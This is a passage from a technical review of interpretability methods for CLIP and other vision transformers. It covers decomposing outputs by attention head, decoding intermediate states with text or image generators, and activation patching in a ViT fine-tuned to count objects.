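The most detailed use of text labels inside CLIP does not decode intermediate states at all. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, take the final image vector and divide it among the parts of the network that wrote it. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final class token is its starting value plus everything the layers added to it:

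$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,z^{0}_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l}P\,a^{l}_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l}P\,m^{l}_{\text{cls}}$$

Here $z^0_{\text{cls}}$ is the class token at the start, and $a^l_{\text{cls}}$ and $m^l_{\text{cls}}$ are what the attention and the MLP of layer $l$ add to it. The attention terms divide further. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds up vectors from all the tokens, weighted by how strongly the class token attends to them. The contribution of token $i$ through head $h$ of layer $l$ is

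$$c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight, $W$ is the head's own matrix and $z_i^{l-1}$ is the token's normalised vector on entering the layer. Adding these contributions over the tokens gives the share of one head. Adding them over layers and heads gives the share of one image position. Every share is a vector in the space that CLIP shares with text, and its inner product with a caption is its part of that caption's score. (Cosines do not add up in this way, which is why the method uses inner products.)

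The equations above leave out the normalisation before $P$, which uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the class token's entries. Gandelsman and colleagues run the picture through the model once and record both. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ fixed, the normalisation multiplies by $\gamma/\sigma$, where $\gamma$ is the learned gain, and adds a constant vector. They absorb the multiplication into $P$ and split the vector equally among the attention terms, which keeps the sum exact. But the equal split is a convention, and $\sigma$ depends on all the terms, so a head's share is not quite what the output would lose if that head were removed.

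To find out which terms matter, they replaced terms with their averages over the ImageNet validation images and measured CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. Averaging every MLP term at once lowered the accuracy of ViT-L-14 only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent, and the largest drop among three models was about 3 percentage points. Averaging the early attention terms also made little difference. Only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect.

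In the classifiers that Vilas and colleagues studied, MLPs near the end of the network had the most influence on the class decoded from image tokens. The result here seems to conflict with that because the sum includes only what each layer writes to the class token. If an MLP writes "dog" into an image token, that information is left out of the sum until a later attention head moves it to the class token, and it is then counted as the head's contribution.

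### How TextSpan labels a head

The last four layers of ViT-L have 64 heads in total. Gandelsman and colleagues labeled each head with TextSpan, an algorithm they wrote that looks for captions along which the head's output varies most from image to image.

1. Collect the head's contribution for many pictures.
2. Encode a large pool of candidate descriptions, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space spanned by the head's outputs.
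3. Take the inner product of each description with every output, and choose the description for which these numbers have the highest variance.
4. Subtract the chosen direction from all the outputs and all the other descriptions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough descriptions.

The subtraction keeps near-synonyms from filling the list. Suppose a head's outputs for four pictures are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and the candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.8, 0.6) and "round" at (0, 1). The outputs' variances along these directions are 9 for "red", 6.12 for "crimson" and 1 for "round", so the algorithm picks "red" first. The subtraction then reduces "crimson" to (0, 0.6), which lowers its variance to 0.36. The variance for "round" stays at 1, so the algorithm picks "round" second.

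A constant offset between image vectors and text vectors doesn't affect variance, so the gap between the two regions distorts the results less than it would with a plain cosine similarity. But variance has no sign, so the head's output may move away from a description on the list.

ChatGPT generated the 3,498 sentences in the pool. As a test, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 64 heads with its projection onto the chosen descriptions and set all the other terms to their averages. With 60 descriptions per head, accuracy was 72.77 per cent, compared with 75.25 per cent for the full model.

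That is less impressive than it sounds, because ViT-L divides 1,024 numbers among 16 heads. Each head's output therefore varies in only about 64 independent directions, and 60 descriptions of almost any content should preserve most of it. A better sign is that the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60.

### How firm the head roles are

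For some heads the descriptions clearly share a theme, and for others they don't:

| Head in ViT-L | Role given | Some of its top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | A semicircular arch; An isosceles triangle; An oval |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | A photo with the letter V; the letter F; the letter D |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | Image with six subjects; Image with four people |
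| Layer 21, head 11 | Places | Photo captured in the Arizona desert; Picture taken in Cyprus |
| Layer 20, head 10 | None | A bowl; Nostalgic pathways; A laptop |
| Layer 21, head 4 | None | An image with dogs; A photo with the letter R; Dramatic skies |

Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that an unclear head may have no coherent role, may respond to something the pool doesn't describe, or may work only in combination with other heads. After seeing the first results, they expanded the pool by asking ChatGPT for more sentences of the kinds they had noticed, such as descriptions of colours and letters. A head that responds to colour can get five colour descriptions only if the pool has enough of them, so the number of clear heads depends partly on this second round of prompting.

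Basile and colleagues compared TextSpan's descriptions of each head with descriptions of the head's first principal component, the direction in which its output varies most. The two sets were nearly the same for the letter head but differed substantially for other heads, which suggests that those heads' roles are spread over several directions. In the late layers, the first component explained only about 10 per cent of a head's variance on average. So "the letter head" is probably an accurate name, but "the location head" may describe only a small part of what that head does. They also found that the main directions of specialised heads stayed similar across datasets, so the roles are not specific to ImageNet.

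Later work mostly agrees that specialised heads exist. *DeAR* (2026) ran TextSpan on a 12-layer CLIP model and found heads for objects, shapes, textures, colours and locations, although the shape head's list of descriptions included "Herringbone pattern". *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that letter-reading heads have been found in late layers more than once. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) introduced a score for how well a head's TextSpan descriptions fit a single concept. But *DeAR* and *Pruning the Paradox* both start from TextSpan's output, so they would inherit its errors.

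Intervening on the heads is a more independent check of their text descriptions. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and CLIP tends to misclassify a bird on the wrong background. Gandelsman and colleagues used the descriptions to pick out the location heads by hand, then replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. The control column shows the best of five tries at removing ten random heads.

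| Model | Unchanged | Location heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

In ViT-B-16, removing heads at random produced more than half of the gain. That fits *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025), which removed the 144 heads of a CLIP model one at a time and found that removing one could raise the model's score at matching pictures and captions by up to 1.2 per cent. An improvement after removing a head is therefore weak evidence about its role unless it clearly beats a random control, as it does in ViT-L-14, by 15 points.

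As another check, the inner products of the image positions' shares with a caption form a heatmap, and a threshold turns the heatmap into an outline of the object. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, this method correctly classified 75.21 per cent of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.27 per cent for the best earlier method in the comparison. The overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area, rose from 47.47 to 54.50 per cent.

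These positions are tokens entering a late attention layer, after many layers have mixed information between squares. In the classifier Vilas and colleagues studied, more than half of the background tokens decoded to the object's class by the end of the network. The segmentation scores suggest that contributions in CLIP stay more local, perhaps because the class token attends mainly to tokens on the object.

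### Encoders trained without text

Many image encoders have no text encoder to supply labels. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to five of them, including DINO and DINOv2, which learn from pictures without labels. A program traces the model's computation backwards and splits its output $z$ into contributions $c_i$. A trained linear map $f_i$ for each contribution then translates it into CLIP's space. Training minimises

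$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\;z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i\big\|f_i^{\top}f_i-I\big\|_F$$

The first part makes the translated contributions add up to roughly CLIP's vector for the same picture. Many sets of maps could achieve that, including sets that shift a feature from one head to another. The second part narrows the choice by pushing each map towards a pure rotation, which preserves the relative strengths of a head's directions.

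They checked the translation on DeiT, a classifier with its own ImageNet labels. They ran TextSpan once with DeiT's class vectors and once through CLIP, then compared the top ten labels for each component. On average, 18.5 per cent matched exactly, against about 1 per cent expected by chance and 8 per cent from a single map shared by all components. Most labels differed, though some of the mismatches were near-synonyms.

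Balasubramanian and colleagues also dispute the idea that each head encodes one property. In the models they studied, several components often encoded the same feature. In Swin and MaxViT, two larger designs, individual components responded weakly to any given feature, but combinations of them encoded it well. They therefore rank components by relevance to a feature instead of giving each component a label. Removing the ten components most specific to location raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all six models tested, from 80.0 to 91.1 per cent in DINO and from 50.7 to 74.4 per cent in CLIP. They do not report a control that removes random components, so these gains are harder to judge than the earlier ones.

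### Direct effects and the logit lens

A logit lens at layer 12 decodes everything the class token has accumulated by that layer, while the decomposition measures how much layer 12 alone adds to the final output. The two are related because the class token at layer 12 is the sum of the decomposition's terms up to that point. But the lens normalises this partial sum by its own standard deviation, while the decomposition uses the one from the last layer. More importantly, a layer's share of the final sum can understate its effect on the output.

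Replacing the early layers' terms in CLIP's final sum with averages hardly changes accuracy. But the replacement happens after the network has finished running, when the late heads have already used image tokens that the early layers built. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only direct effects.

Their follow-up measures one of the missing routes. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, trace what a single MLP neuron contributes to the output by way of later attention heads. If neuron $n$ of layer $l$ has activation $p_i$ at token $i$ and writes the vector $w$, this second-order effect is

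$$\phi=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\,\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,w\big)$$

The first bracket depends on the picture, while the second depends only on the model's weights and gives a direction in the shared space that can be described in words. MLPs with almost no direct effect turned out to matter through their second-order effects. In the 12-layer ViT-B-32, averaging these effects did the most damage in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. A typical neuron had a noticeable effect on fewer than 2 per cent of pictures and was often linked to unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

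They also averaged the activations of a whole MLP layer inside the running network, which captures every route by which the layer affects the output. They call this the indirect effect, which differs from the restored share in causal tracing. Averaging layer 9's activations lowered accuracy to 52.3 per cent, whereas averaging only its second-order effects lowered it to 29.6 per cent.

Removing one route does more damage than removing all of them. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a missing component. Later layers can compensate only if they run on the changed input, but the second-order figure comes from subtracting a term from the output. It therefore shows how much of the answer passes through those heads and overstates how much the model would lose without the neurons. Causal tracing overwrites CLIP's tokens while the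 network runs, so its results include any such compensation.

### Whether intermediate states align with text

All of these measurements apply $P$ to parts of the final output, where training has aligned image and text vectors. There is much less evidence that whole intermediate states also align with text. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) credits Joseph's 2024 post with showing that a classifier head can decode CLIP's intermediate states, but the post's evidence is maps of a few photographs, not a score over a dataset.

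Hugo Fry tried and failed to name sparse autoencoder features automatically using text. He had trained the autoencoder on the class token at a late layer of a large CLIP model, and many of its features looked coherent. For example, the images that most activated one feature all showed animals eating other animals. He projected each feature's direction into the shared space and compared it with the caption "A photo of a {label}" for every ImageNet class, but the top labels did not explain the features. Using the autoencoder's output directions instead of its input directions didn't help, and neither did adding its bias vector.

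Fry spent less than a day on this and gave no scores, so it is a weak negative result. A lack of alignment is also only one possible explanation. ImageNet has no label for animals eating other animals, and the layers after the autoencoder may still change the coordinates. All the captions also share a common component, which can outweigh the differences between them. Dreyer and colleagues reduce the effect of this shared component in their own labelling by subtracting the score of an empty caption. They also represent each feature by averaging the CLIP vectors of the pictures that activate it most, rather than by decoding its direction.

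Dreyer and colleagues tested the lens on sparse-autoencoder features at the last block, where no later layer can change the coordinates. They removed features from ViT-L/14 in the order of their lens scores and tracked how CLIP's score for the correct class fell. A lower average score during removal means the order better reflected which features mattered. The average was 20.0 per cent for the lens, about 25.5 for a random order, and 17 to 18 for integrated gradients, an established attribution method that takes account of the particular picture. The lens scores therefore identified important features better than a random order did, but less well than integrated gradients.

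Their algebra shows that, to a good approximation, a feature's effect on the score is its activation strength times the difference between its lens score and a correction for how closely it already aligns with the whole image vector. The plain lens loses accuracy because it leaves out the activation strength and the correction. It gives a feature the same score whether the feature is barely active in an image or dominates it.

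At the last block, feature directions line up with text to some extent. Fry's failure one or more layers earlier could mean that the alignment appears only at the end. But he also used different features and a different test, which was whether the closest captions described each feature. A fairer test would decode the class token at every layer against one fixed list of captions, with and without a tuned lens. Another approach avoids captions and generates pictures from the intermediate vectors.

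## Reading an image encoder by generating pictures

Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, feed a vision transformer's intermediate vector to an image generator and look at the picture it produces. They accept that the logit lens runs on a vision transformer without technical difficulty, but object that its output is a list of class labels, which has no entries for most of what a visual layer could represent, such as texture, pose or layout. Someone could train a probe for each missing feature, but it is unclear which features to choose, or how many.

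### Diffusion Lens on text encoders

The idea comes from Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, who studied text-to-image generators. These have a text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the vectors as a guide to the picture it should reach. Toker and colleagues took the vectors from layer $\ell$ instead of the last layer, applied the encoder's final normalisation and ran the diffusion model as usual:

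$$I = \text{Diff}(\text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell])$$

Diffusion Lens works like the logit lens, with the diffusion model in place of the output matrix, and it needs no training either. Unlike the logit lens, it passes the vectors of all the prompt's tokens to the diffusion model together. Without the final normalisation, the pictures were meaningless.

They tested the image generators Deep Floyd, whose text encoder is the language model T5, and Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP text encoder. For each prompt, they generated images from every fourth layer of the text encoder, using four random seeds. Human annotators and GPT-4V then answered roughly 66,560 questions about the images. In Deep Floyd, a single object typically appeared between layers 4 and 16, an object in the right colour between layers 16 and 20, and two coloured objects between layers 20 and 24. Rare animals appeared later than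 common ones, and often looked like a different animal first.

The rare animals point to a limit of reading a vector by generating pictures. A generator can't draw "an animal" without drawing a particular one, in some colour and against some background, so the picture, like an ImageNet label, can be more specific than the vector.

Toker and colleagues attribute to Meng and colleagues, among others, the view that facts are local to specific layers. They take the gradual improvement as evidence against this view. But the pictures depend on when information takes a form the diffusion model can use, and causal tracing doesn't measure that.

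### Drawing the class token

Most image encoders don't come with a generator. Takatsuki and colleagues chose one that does, CLIP ViT-bigG/14, which has 48 blocks with 16 attention heads each and serves as the image encoder of the text-to-image model Kandinsky 2.2. The model card, Kandinsky Community's *Kandinsky 2.2*, describes a design based on unCLIP, which Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, introduced. In unCLIP, one model translates a caption into a CLIP image vector, and a diffusion decoder turns the image vector into a picture. The lens needs only the decoder. With $P$ as CLIP's output matrix and $x_\ell$ as the class token after layer $\ell$, it amounts to

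$$I = \text{Diff}(P\,\text{LayerNorm}[x_\ell])$$

Takatsuki and colleagues tried this on eight ImageNet photographs. The generated pictures began to resemble the input around layer 30. The researchers report that with text encoders the pictures are meaningful from the first layer, and they attribute the difference to the different nature of images and text.

A more specific explanation is that the two lenses start from different vectors. A prompt's vectors identify its words before the encoder processes them, whereas CLIP's class token starts out the same for every photograph and has to gather all its information through attention. The image tokens may represent the object much earlier, but Takatsuki and colleagues leave generating pictures from them to future work. A mismatch in coordinates could also delay the resemblance, since the lens has no trained map to correct for it. So layer 30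 is roughly where the lens can start to draw the object from the class token, but CLIP may have recognised the object earlier.

### Why single heads come out wrong

The same method works badly on the output of a single attention head or MLP. Many of these outputs produced similar pictures that had little to do with the photograph. A few heads near the end of the network were exceptions, such as one in the last block whose picture resembled a snake.

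The final normalisation probably accounts for part of the failure. Suppose a head adds (0.1, −0.1, 0) to a stream with entries around 10. Normalising the head's output on its own gives (1.22, −1.22, 0), the same result as normalising (10, −10, 0). The lens therefore scales a small correction up to the size of a whole image vector, but the decoder learned to generate pictures only from whole image vectors.

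Other experiments suggest that generators work poorly on unfamiliar vectors. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, a 2024 paper that used another unCLIP decoder, had to rescale its vectors to the right length before decoding them. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that searches for a picture whose vector matches a chosen one. The method worked well on vectors from real photographs, but even after rescaling, it produced barely recognisable objects from CLIP's caption vectors, which lie in a separate region of the shared space.

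### The Diffusion Steering Lens

Takatsuki and colleagues' repair, the Diffusion Steering Lens, draws what one head or MLP contributes directly to the output. It works as follows:

1. Run the encoder on the photograph and record the chosen output, $x$.
2. Run the encoder on an image of random Gaussian noise. Record the same head's or MLP's output, $x^*$, and the outputs of all later heads and MLPs.
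3. Run the noise image again, but replace the chosen output with $x^* + \alpha(x - x^*)$, where $\alpha = 100$.
4. Hold every later head and MLP at its recorded value from the noise run, so that none of them can react to the change.
5. Pass the encoder's final output to the diffusion decoder, which draws it in 25 steps.

With $\alpha = 1$, step 3 would restore the clean activation, as in causal tracing. Step 4 removes the later layers' reactions, which causal tracing would include. This leaves the direct contribution, which the text-based decomposition describes with captions.

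The effect of $\alpha$ follows from the residual sum. Because nothing downstream can react, the final class token is its value in the noise run, $z^*$, plus the amplified difference:

$$z = z^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*)$$

Takatsuki and colleagues report noisy pictures at low $\alpha$ and stable ones above 10. At low $\alpha$, the noise image still dominates the sum. At high $\alpha$, the difference dominates, and the normalisation then cancels its scale:

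$$\text{LayerNorm}[z^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*)] \;\to\; \text{LayerNorm}[x - x^*] \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

In this limit, the method is the ordinary Diffusion Lens applied to $x - x^*$ instead of $x$. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the subtraction, which removes the part of a head's output that is the same for every picture. Takatsuki and colleagues don't test the subtraction separately. How close $\alpha = 100$ comes to the limit depends on the head.

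A drawback of the limit is that the picture shows what kind of contribution a head makes but not how large it is. Two heads that write in the same direction give the same picture, even if one writes ten times as much.

With the new method, more heads produced pictures that resembled the photograph, including some heads in earlier layers. For example, the picture from head 4 in layer 36 was closer to the one from the residual stream.

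### Two checks by removing heads

Takatsuki and colleagues then removed attention heads to test whether the pictures matched what the heads do. They report both results as plots, without correlation coefficients or average distances, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. Neither test covers MLPs.

The first check tests whether heads whose pictures resemble the photograph have more effect on the encoder's output. It measures the cosine similarity between each head's picture and the photograph in CLIP's output space, then removes the head and measures how far the encoder's output moves. Removing heads with more similar pictures tended to change the output more, but the relation was weaker for pictures from the original Diffusion Lens.

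Removing some heads with very similar pictures hardly changed the output. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest self-repair as the reason. The amplification could also explain this, since a head that writes very little can still produce a clear picture.

In a second, more specific check, they pasted an object, such as a flower, onto ImageNet photographs and generated a picture of each head's contribution. They then used LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, to classify whether the main subject of each picture was a clearly visible flower. They removed the heads whose pictures were classified as showing one, one after another, from the last layer backwards. If the pictures are accurate, this should move the encoder's output towards its output for the photograph without the flower.

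They compared the result with two other ways of choosing heads:

| Choice of heads | How it works |
|---|---|
| Steering lens | Heads whose pictures show the pasted object |
| Random | The same number of heads per layer, drawn from those with a "no", repeated 50 times |
| Search | Heads whose removal moves the output towards the target, within a set limit on the loss of similarity to the starting output |

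The heads chosen with the steering lens moved the output further towards the original photograph's output than random heads did, and almost as far as the heads chosen by the search. Takatsuki and colleagues report similar results for a clock, a car, a Santa and a fence. They call the search theoretically optimal, which seems too strong, because it judges heads one at a time and can miss combinations. Coming close to the search is still a good result for the steering lens, because only the search had access to the target output.

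### Which details come from the generator

An unCLIP decoder is supposed to add details that the CLIP vector lacks. Ramesh and colleagues present this as a strength, because their decoder can change those details to produce variations of an image. There may be many such details, since Li, Zhao and colleagues cite evidence in *un$^2$CLIP* that CLIP is poor at distinguishing fine differences between images. The added detail is a problem for a lens, because a viewer can't tell from one picture which details came from the activation.

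Researchers who reconstruct what people see from their brain activity have run into the same problem. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) argues that modern generators make it unsafe to treat a realistic picture as a sign of a faithful one, as people used to. According to the review *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best picture. The review also warns that a picture of a typical member of the right class can score well on CLIP similarity.

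That warning applies to Takatsuki and colleagues' first check, which uses CLIP similarity to decide whether a head's picture resembles the photograph. If a head encodes only "dog" and the decoder supplies a typical dog, the similarity could still be high. The link to the output suggests that the head matters, but not that it encodes the dog's colour or pose.

The overlay check is better evidence against the decoder inventing content. Removing the "flower" heads worked better than removing random ones, which should not have happened if the decoder had been adding flowers on its own. This suggests that the main subject of the pictures comes from the encoder, at least on average. The check doesn't show the same for finer details, because LLaVA-NeXT was asked only about the main subject, and a picture with the wrong kind of flower would have passed.

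*BrainBits* (2024) recommends comparing reconstructions with a random baseline (what the generator achieves without information from the brain) and a ceiling (what it achieves with a perfect vector). In their supplement, Takatsuki and colleagues reconstruct the photographs with pasted objects, which is something like the ceiling, but they report no random baseline. They could, for example, replace the photograph in step 1 with a second noise image and count how often LLaVA-NeXT still finds a flower.

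Repeated sampling could help show which of the finer details come from the vector. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, drew many pictures from the same vector. They attributed what stayed the same to the vector and what varied to the generator. This can mislead, because a generator that puts grass under every cow will do so in every sample, whether or not the vector encodes grass. Takatsuki and colleagues don't report repeated samples for a head.

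Another test is to feed the generated picture back into the encoder and compare the new vector with the original. Bordes and colleagues did this for two encoders and found that, among 50,000 validation photographs, the one closest to the generated picture was almost always the original. Shirahama and colleagues later tested the same type of decoder on a different encoder, a ResNet-50 classifier, with 200 photographs. They measured squared distances from each photograph's vector:

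| Picture compared with the original photograph | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|
| Found by Shirahama and colleagues' search | 8.6 |
| Nearest other real photograph | 70.7 |
| Drawn by the trained decoder | 277.2 |

The trained decoder's pictures looked plausible, but the squared distance from their vectors to the target was on average about four times that of the nearest real photograph's vector. Even apart from the change of encoder, this doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a generated picture can be far from every real photograph and still be closer to the right one than to any other. The ranking test is easier to pass, so studies using a lens that relies on a trained decoder should report distances as well.

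### Encoders without a generator

The steering lens needs a decoder trained on the output of the encoder under study, a limitation Takatsuki and colleagues list. The classifiers in Vilas and colleagues' study have no such decoder. Bordes and colleagues trained a separate one for each representation they examined, and Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) say the reconstruction method in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* applies to any vision encoder. Training a new decoder for each encoder also makes the encoders harder to compare, because a difference between two pictures may come from the decoders.

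More encoders now have decoders because developers of image generators want them. *PixelDiT2* (2026) describes representation autoencoders, which pair a frozen vision encoder with a trained decoder. These decoders use the vectors of the image squares rather than a class token, so they might work for the image tokens that Takatsuki and colleagues left out. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) finds that frozen encoders retain low-level detail, which would reduce how much detail the decoder adds that isn't in the encoding.

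Shirahama and colleagues' search doesn't need a decoder trained for the encoder, because it steers an existing version of Stable Diffusion towards the target vector. But it averaged about two and a half hours per picture on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, drawing one picture for each of the 768 heads of ViT-bigG/14 would take about 78 days for a single photograph, or longer if the larger encoder slowed the search down.

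## Restoring activations in a vision transformer that counts objects

Decoding a label or generating a picture from an activation shows what a researcher can read from it, but not whether the model uses that information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested both in a vision transformer they fine-tuned to count objects. They copied activations between pictures that differ by one object, and trained linear probes to read the count at each layer. The probes often could not read the count from the tokens whose copied activations could change the model's answer.

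### The model and its pictures

Huang and Chang took a ViT-B/32 trained to classify ImageNet photographs and gave it a new output layer with ten classes, one for each count from 1 to 10. The model has 12 layers, which they number from 0 to 11.

The dataset has 1,000 generated pictures, 100 for each count, and three-quarters of them were used for training. The objects are black squares and rectangles on an empty background. The model divides each picture into a grid, and a square fills exactly one cell while a rectangle fills exactly three, so each object has its own image tokens. Because a rectangle counts as one object, the model can't get the answer by adding up the black cells. After 225 passes through the training data, the model correctly counted the objects in every training and test picture.

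### Six experiments on one pair

In the main example, the clean picture contains a square, A, and a rectangle, B. The corrupted picture is the same except that B is missing. The model answers 2 for the clean picture and 1 for the corrupted one.

Each experiment copies a vector from one run into the same position and layer of the other. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted run restores an activation, as in causal tracing, and three of the experiments copy in the opposite direction. Huang and Chang repeated each experiment at every layer and measured the difference between two of the model's scores:

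$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(2) - \text{logit}(1)$$

A positive value means that the model scores 2 higher than 1. The paper plots the values as curves and describes in its text where the answer flips.

| Experiment | What they copied | Direction | Answer | Where it flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object B | Clean to corrupted | 1 → 2 | Early layers |
| 2 | The empty cells in B's place | Corrupted to clean | 2 → 1 | Early layers |
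| 3 | Object A | Clean to corrupted | 1 → 2 | Middle layers |
| 4 | Object A | Corrupted to clean | 2 → 1 | Middle layers |
| 5 | Class token | Clean to corrupted | 1 → 2 | Final layers |
| 6 | Class token | Corrupted to clean | 2 → 1 | Final layers |

The experiments come in pairs because restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the original behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains. If two tokens hold the same information, for example, restoring either one might be enough, but neither would be necessary. Here the two directions agree on the depth at which each token matters.

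### How an unchanged object changes the count

Huang and Chang ran the model on a picture of objects A and B and on a picture of A alone, with A in the same place in both. When they moved A's middle-layer vector from the two-object run into the one-object run, the answer changed from 1 to 2, even though they had restored nothing at B's position.

A's token starts out the same in both runs because its cell has the same pixels and position. Any later difference must have reached it through attention, either from the tokens for B's cells or from other tokens that had already attended to them. By the middle layers, A's token therefore contains information about the rest of the picture that the later layers use.

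The paper's appendix repeats the experiment with more objects, and the results suggest that A's token contains something less exact than the number 2.

| Clean picture | Corrupted picture | Restored objects | Highest answer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, two squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2 | 7–8 |
| Rectangle, two squares | Two squares | Both squares | 3 | 6–9 |
| Rectangle, three squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2 | 6–8 |
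| Rectangle, three squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and one missing square | 3 | 6–7 |

In the first three rows, as in the original pair, the restored tokens belong to objects that both pictures show. The answer rose by one every time, whether the corrupted picture lacked one, two or three objects. So the token may carry a signal closer to "one more" than to a total. A two-object picture can't distinguish these, because either signal would give 2. The later layers may also combine the restored tokens with all the others and produce a number in between. Restoring the rectangle and two of the missing squares in the four-object picture never brought the answer back to 4.

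Huang and Chang conclude that the count in middle-layer object tokens is inaccurate. They tested 20 pairs and report that the general pattern held.

### Where probes can read the count

They sampled one object token, one background token and the class token from each picture, and trained linear probes on these tokens to predict the count. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Layers | Changing an object token flips the answer | Probe on object tokens | Changing the class token flips the answer | Probe on the class token |
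|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Yes, for the object that differs | Low | No | Low |
| Middle | Yes, even for an object in both pictures | Rising, below 90% | No | Above 90% |
| Final | No | Above 90% | Yes | The model's own output layer reads it with 100% accuracy |

The mismatch in the early layers is unsurprising because the probes tested only for the total number of objects, and an early token can encode that its cell is black without encoding how many other objects there are.

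In the middle layers, the probes may understate what the object tokens contain. Each probe had about 750 training examples and 768 inputs, so it could fit the training set without learning a rule that generalises. The class-token probe had the same number of examples and inputs and still passed 90 per cent, so a lack of data can't fully explain the object-token results. Object tokens also come from different positions in different pictures, which probably makes them harder to read with a single linear map. Training on every object token, instead of one per picture, would have been a fairer test.

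### What the architecture guarantees

The setup guarantees some of these results. Copying all of B's tokens before the first layer turns the corrupted input into the clean one, so the answer must become 2. Copying A's token or the class token at that point can't change anything, because both are the same in the two runs. After the last layer, the output depends only on the class token, so copying it must transfer the whole answer. Copying an image token there must do nothing, even if the count is easy to read from it.

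Huang and Chang found that, between these endpoints, the count reaches the tokens of unrelated objects, and those tokens lose their influence before the architecture requires it. In the four-object example, restoring the rectangle had no lasting effect on the answer from layer 9 onwards, although at least one attention layer could still have carried its content to the class token.

They suggest that attention has stopped moving the count into the class token by then. The unrestored tokens may instead outweigh the restored ones. In the final layers, probes can decode the count from object and background tokens all over the picture, and the experiment replaces only a few of them.

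Experiment 6 helps decide between these explanations because it effectively restores every image token at once. A clean run with a corrupted class token has the same state as a corrupted run with all its image tokens restored. The answer stayed at 2 until the final layers, so the image tokens as a group determined it even after the class token held a readable count of its own. The text doesn't give the exact layer at which this ends, so it's unclear whether the group still mattered at layers 9 and 10, where the rectangle alone did not.

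The same reasoning explains why the class token can have so little influence in the middle layers even when the count can be read from it. Attention is still adding information to it from the image tokens, which carry the count of the picture they came from. Huang and Chang propose this account but call it preliminary. Knocking out the late attention from image tokens to the class token would test it by showing whether the count already in the class token is enough for a correct answer.

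### Early class tokens in photograph classifiers

*Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used*, an informal lab note from January 2026, describes a related test on ImageNet photographs with five pretrained models: ViT-B/16, DeiT, BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP. The test shuffles the class (CLS) tokens among 128 pictures at one layer, then runs the remaining layers. Each picture keeps its own image tokens, but nearly all get another picture's class token.

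Linear probes found more class information in the class token at each successive depth, but shuffling that token reduced the models' accuracy only in the last layers. DeiT and DINOv2 also use other tokens for their output, which could have hidden an effect, so the note repeats the test with those tokens switched off. Accuracy then fell to chance when the class token was shuffled at the last layer, which confirms that the shuffle works.

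The CLIP results add little to the evidence. Shuffling class tokens made almost no difference at any layer, which is unsurprising because the version of CLIP in the note averages the image tokens, whereas the original uses the class token.

The title's "not used" is also a little strong. The test shows that the models can do without the early information in the class token when their image tokens are intact. The later layers might still draw on it if the image tokens were damaged, or use it in ways that don't affect accuracy.

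The note also decodes the class token of ViT-B/16 with the model's final classifier, as Vilas and colleagues did. At layer 5, the correct class ranked first in about 10 per cent of pictures, while class identifiability was about 95 per cent. Probes trained for each layer did substantially better than the final classifier, which suggests that the class token's coordinates change with depth. Even a correct lens reading at this layer would describe information that the model does not need.

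### Consequences for lens readings

A logit lens is in effect a linear probe that uses the model's output matrix as its weights. Decoding "dog" from an image token doesn't show that the model uses that information, and the same limit applies to the trained probes of Vilas and colleagues.

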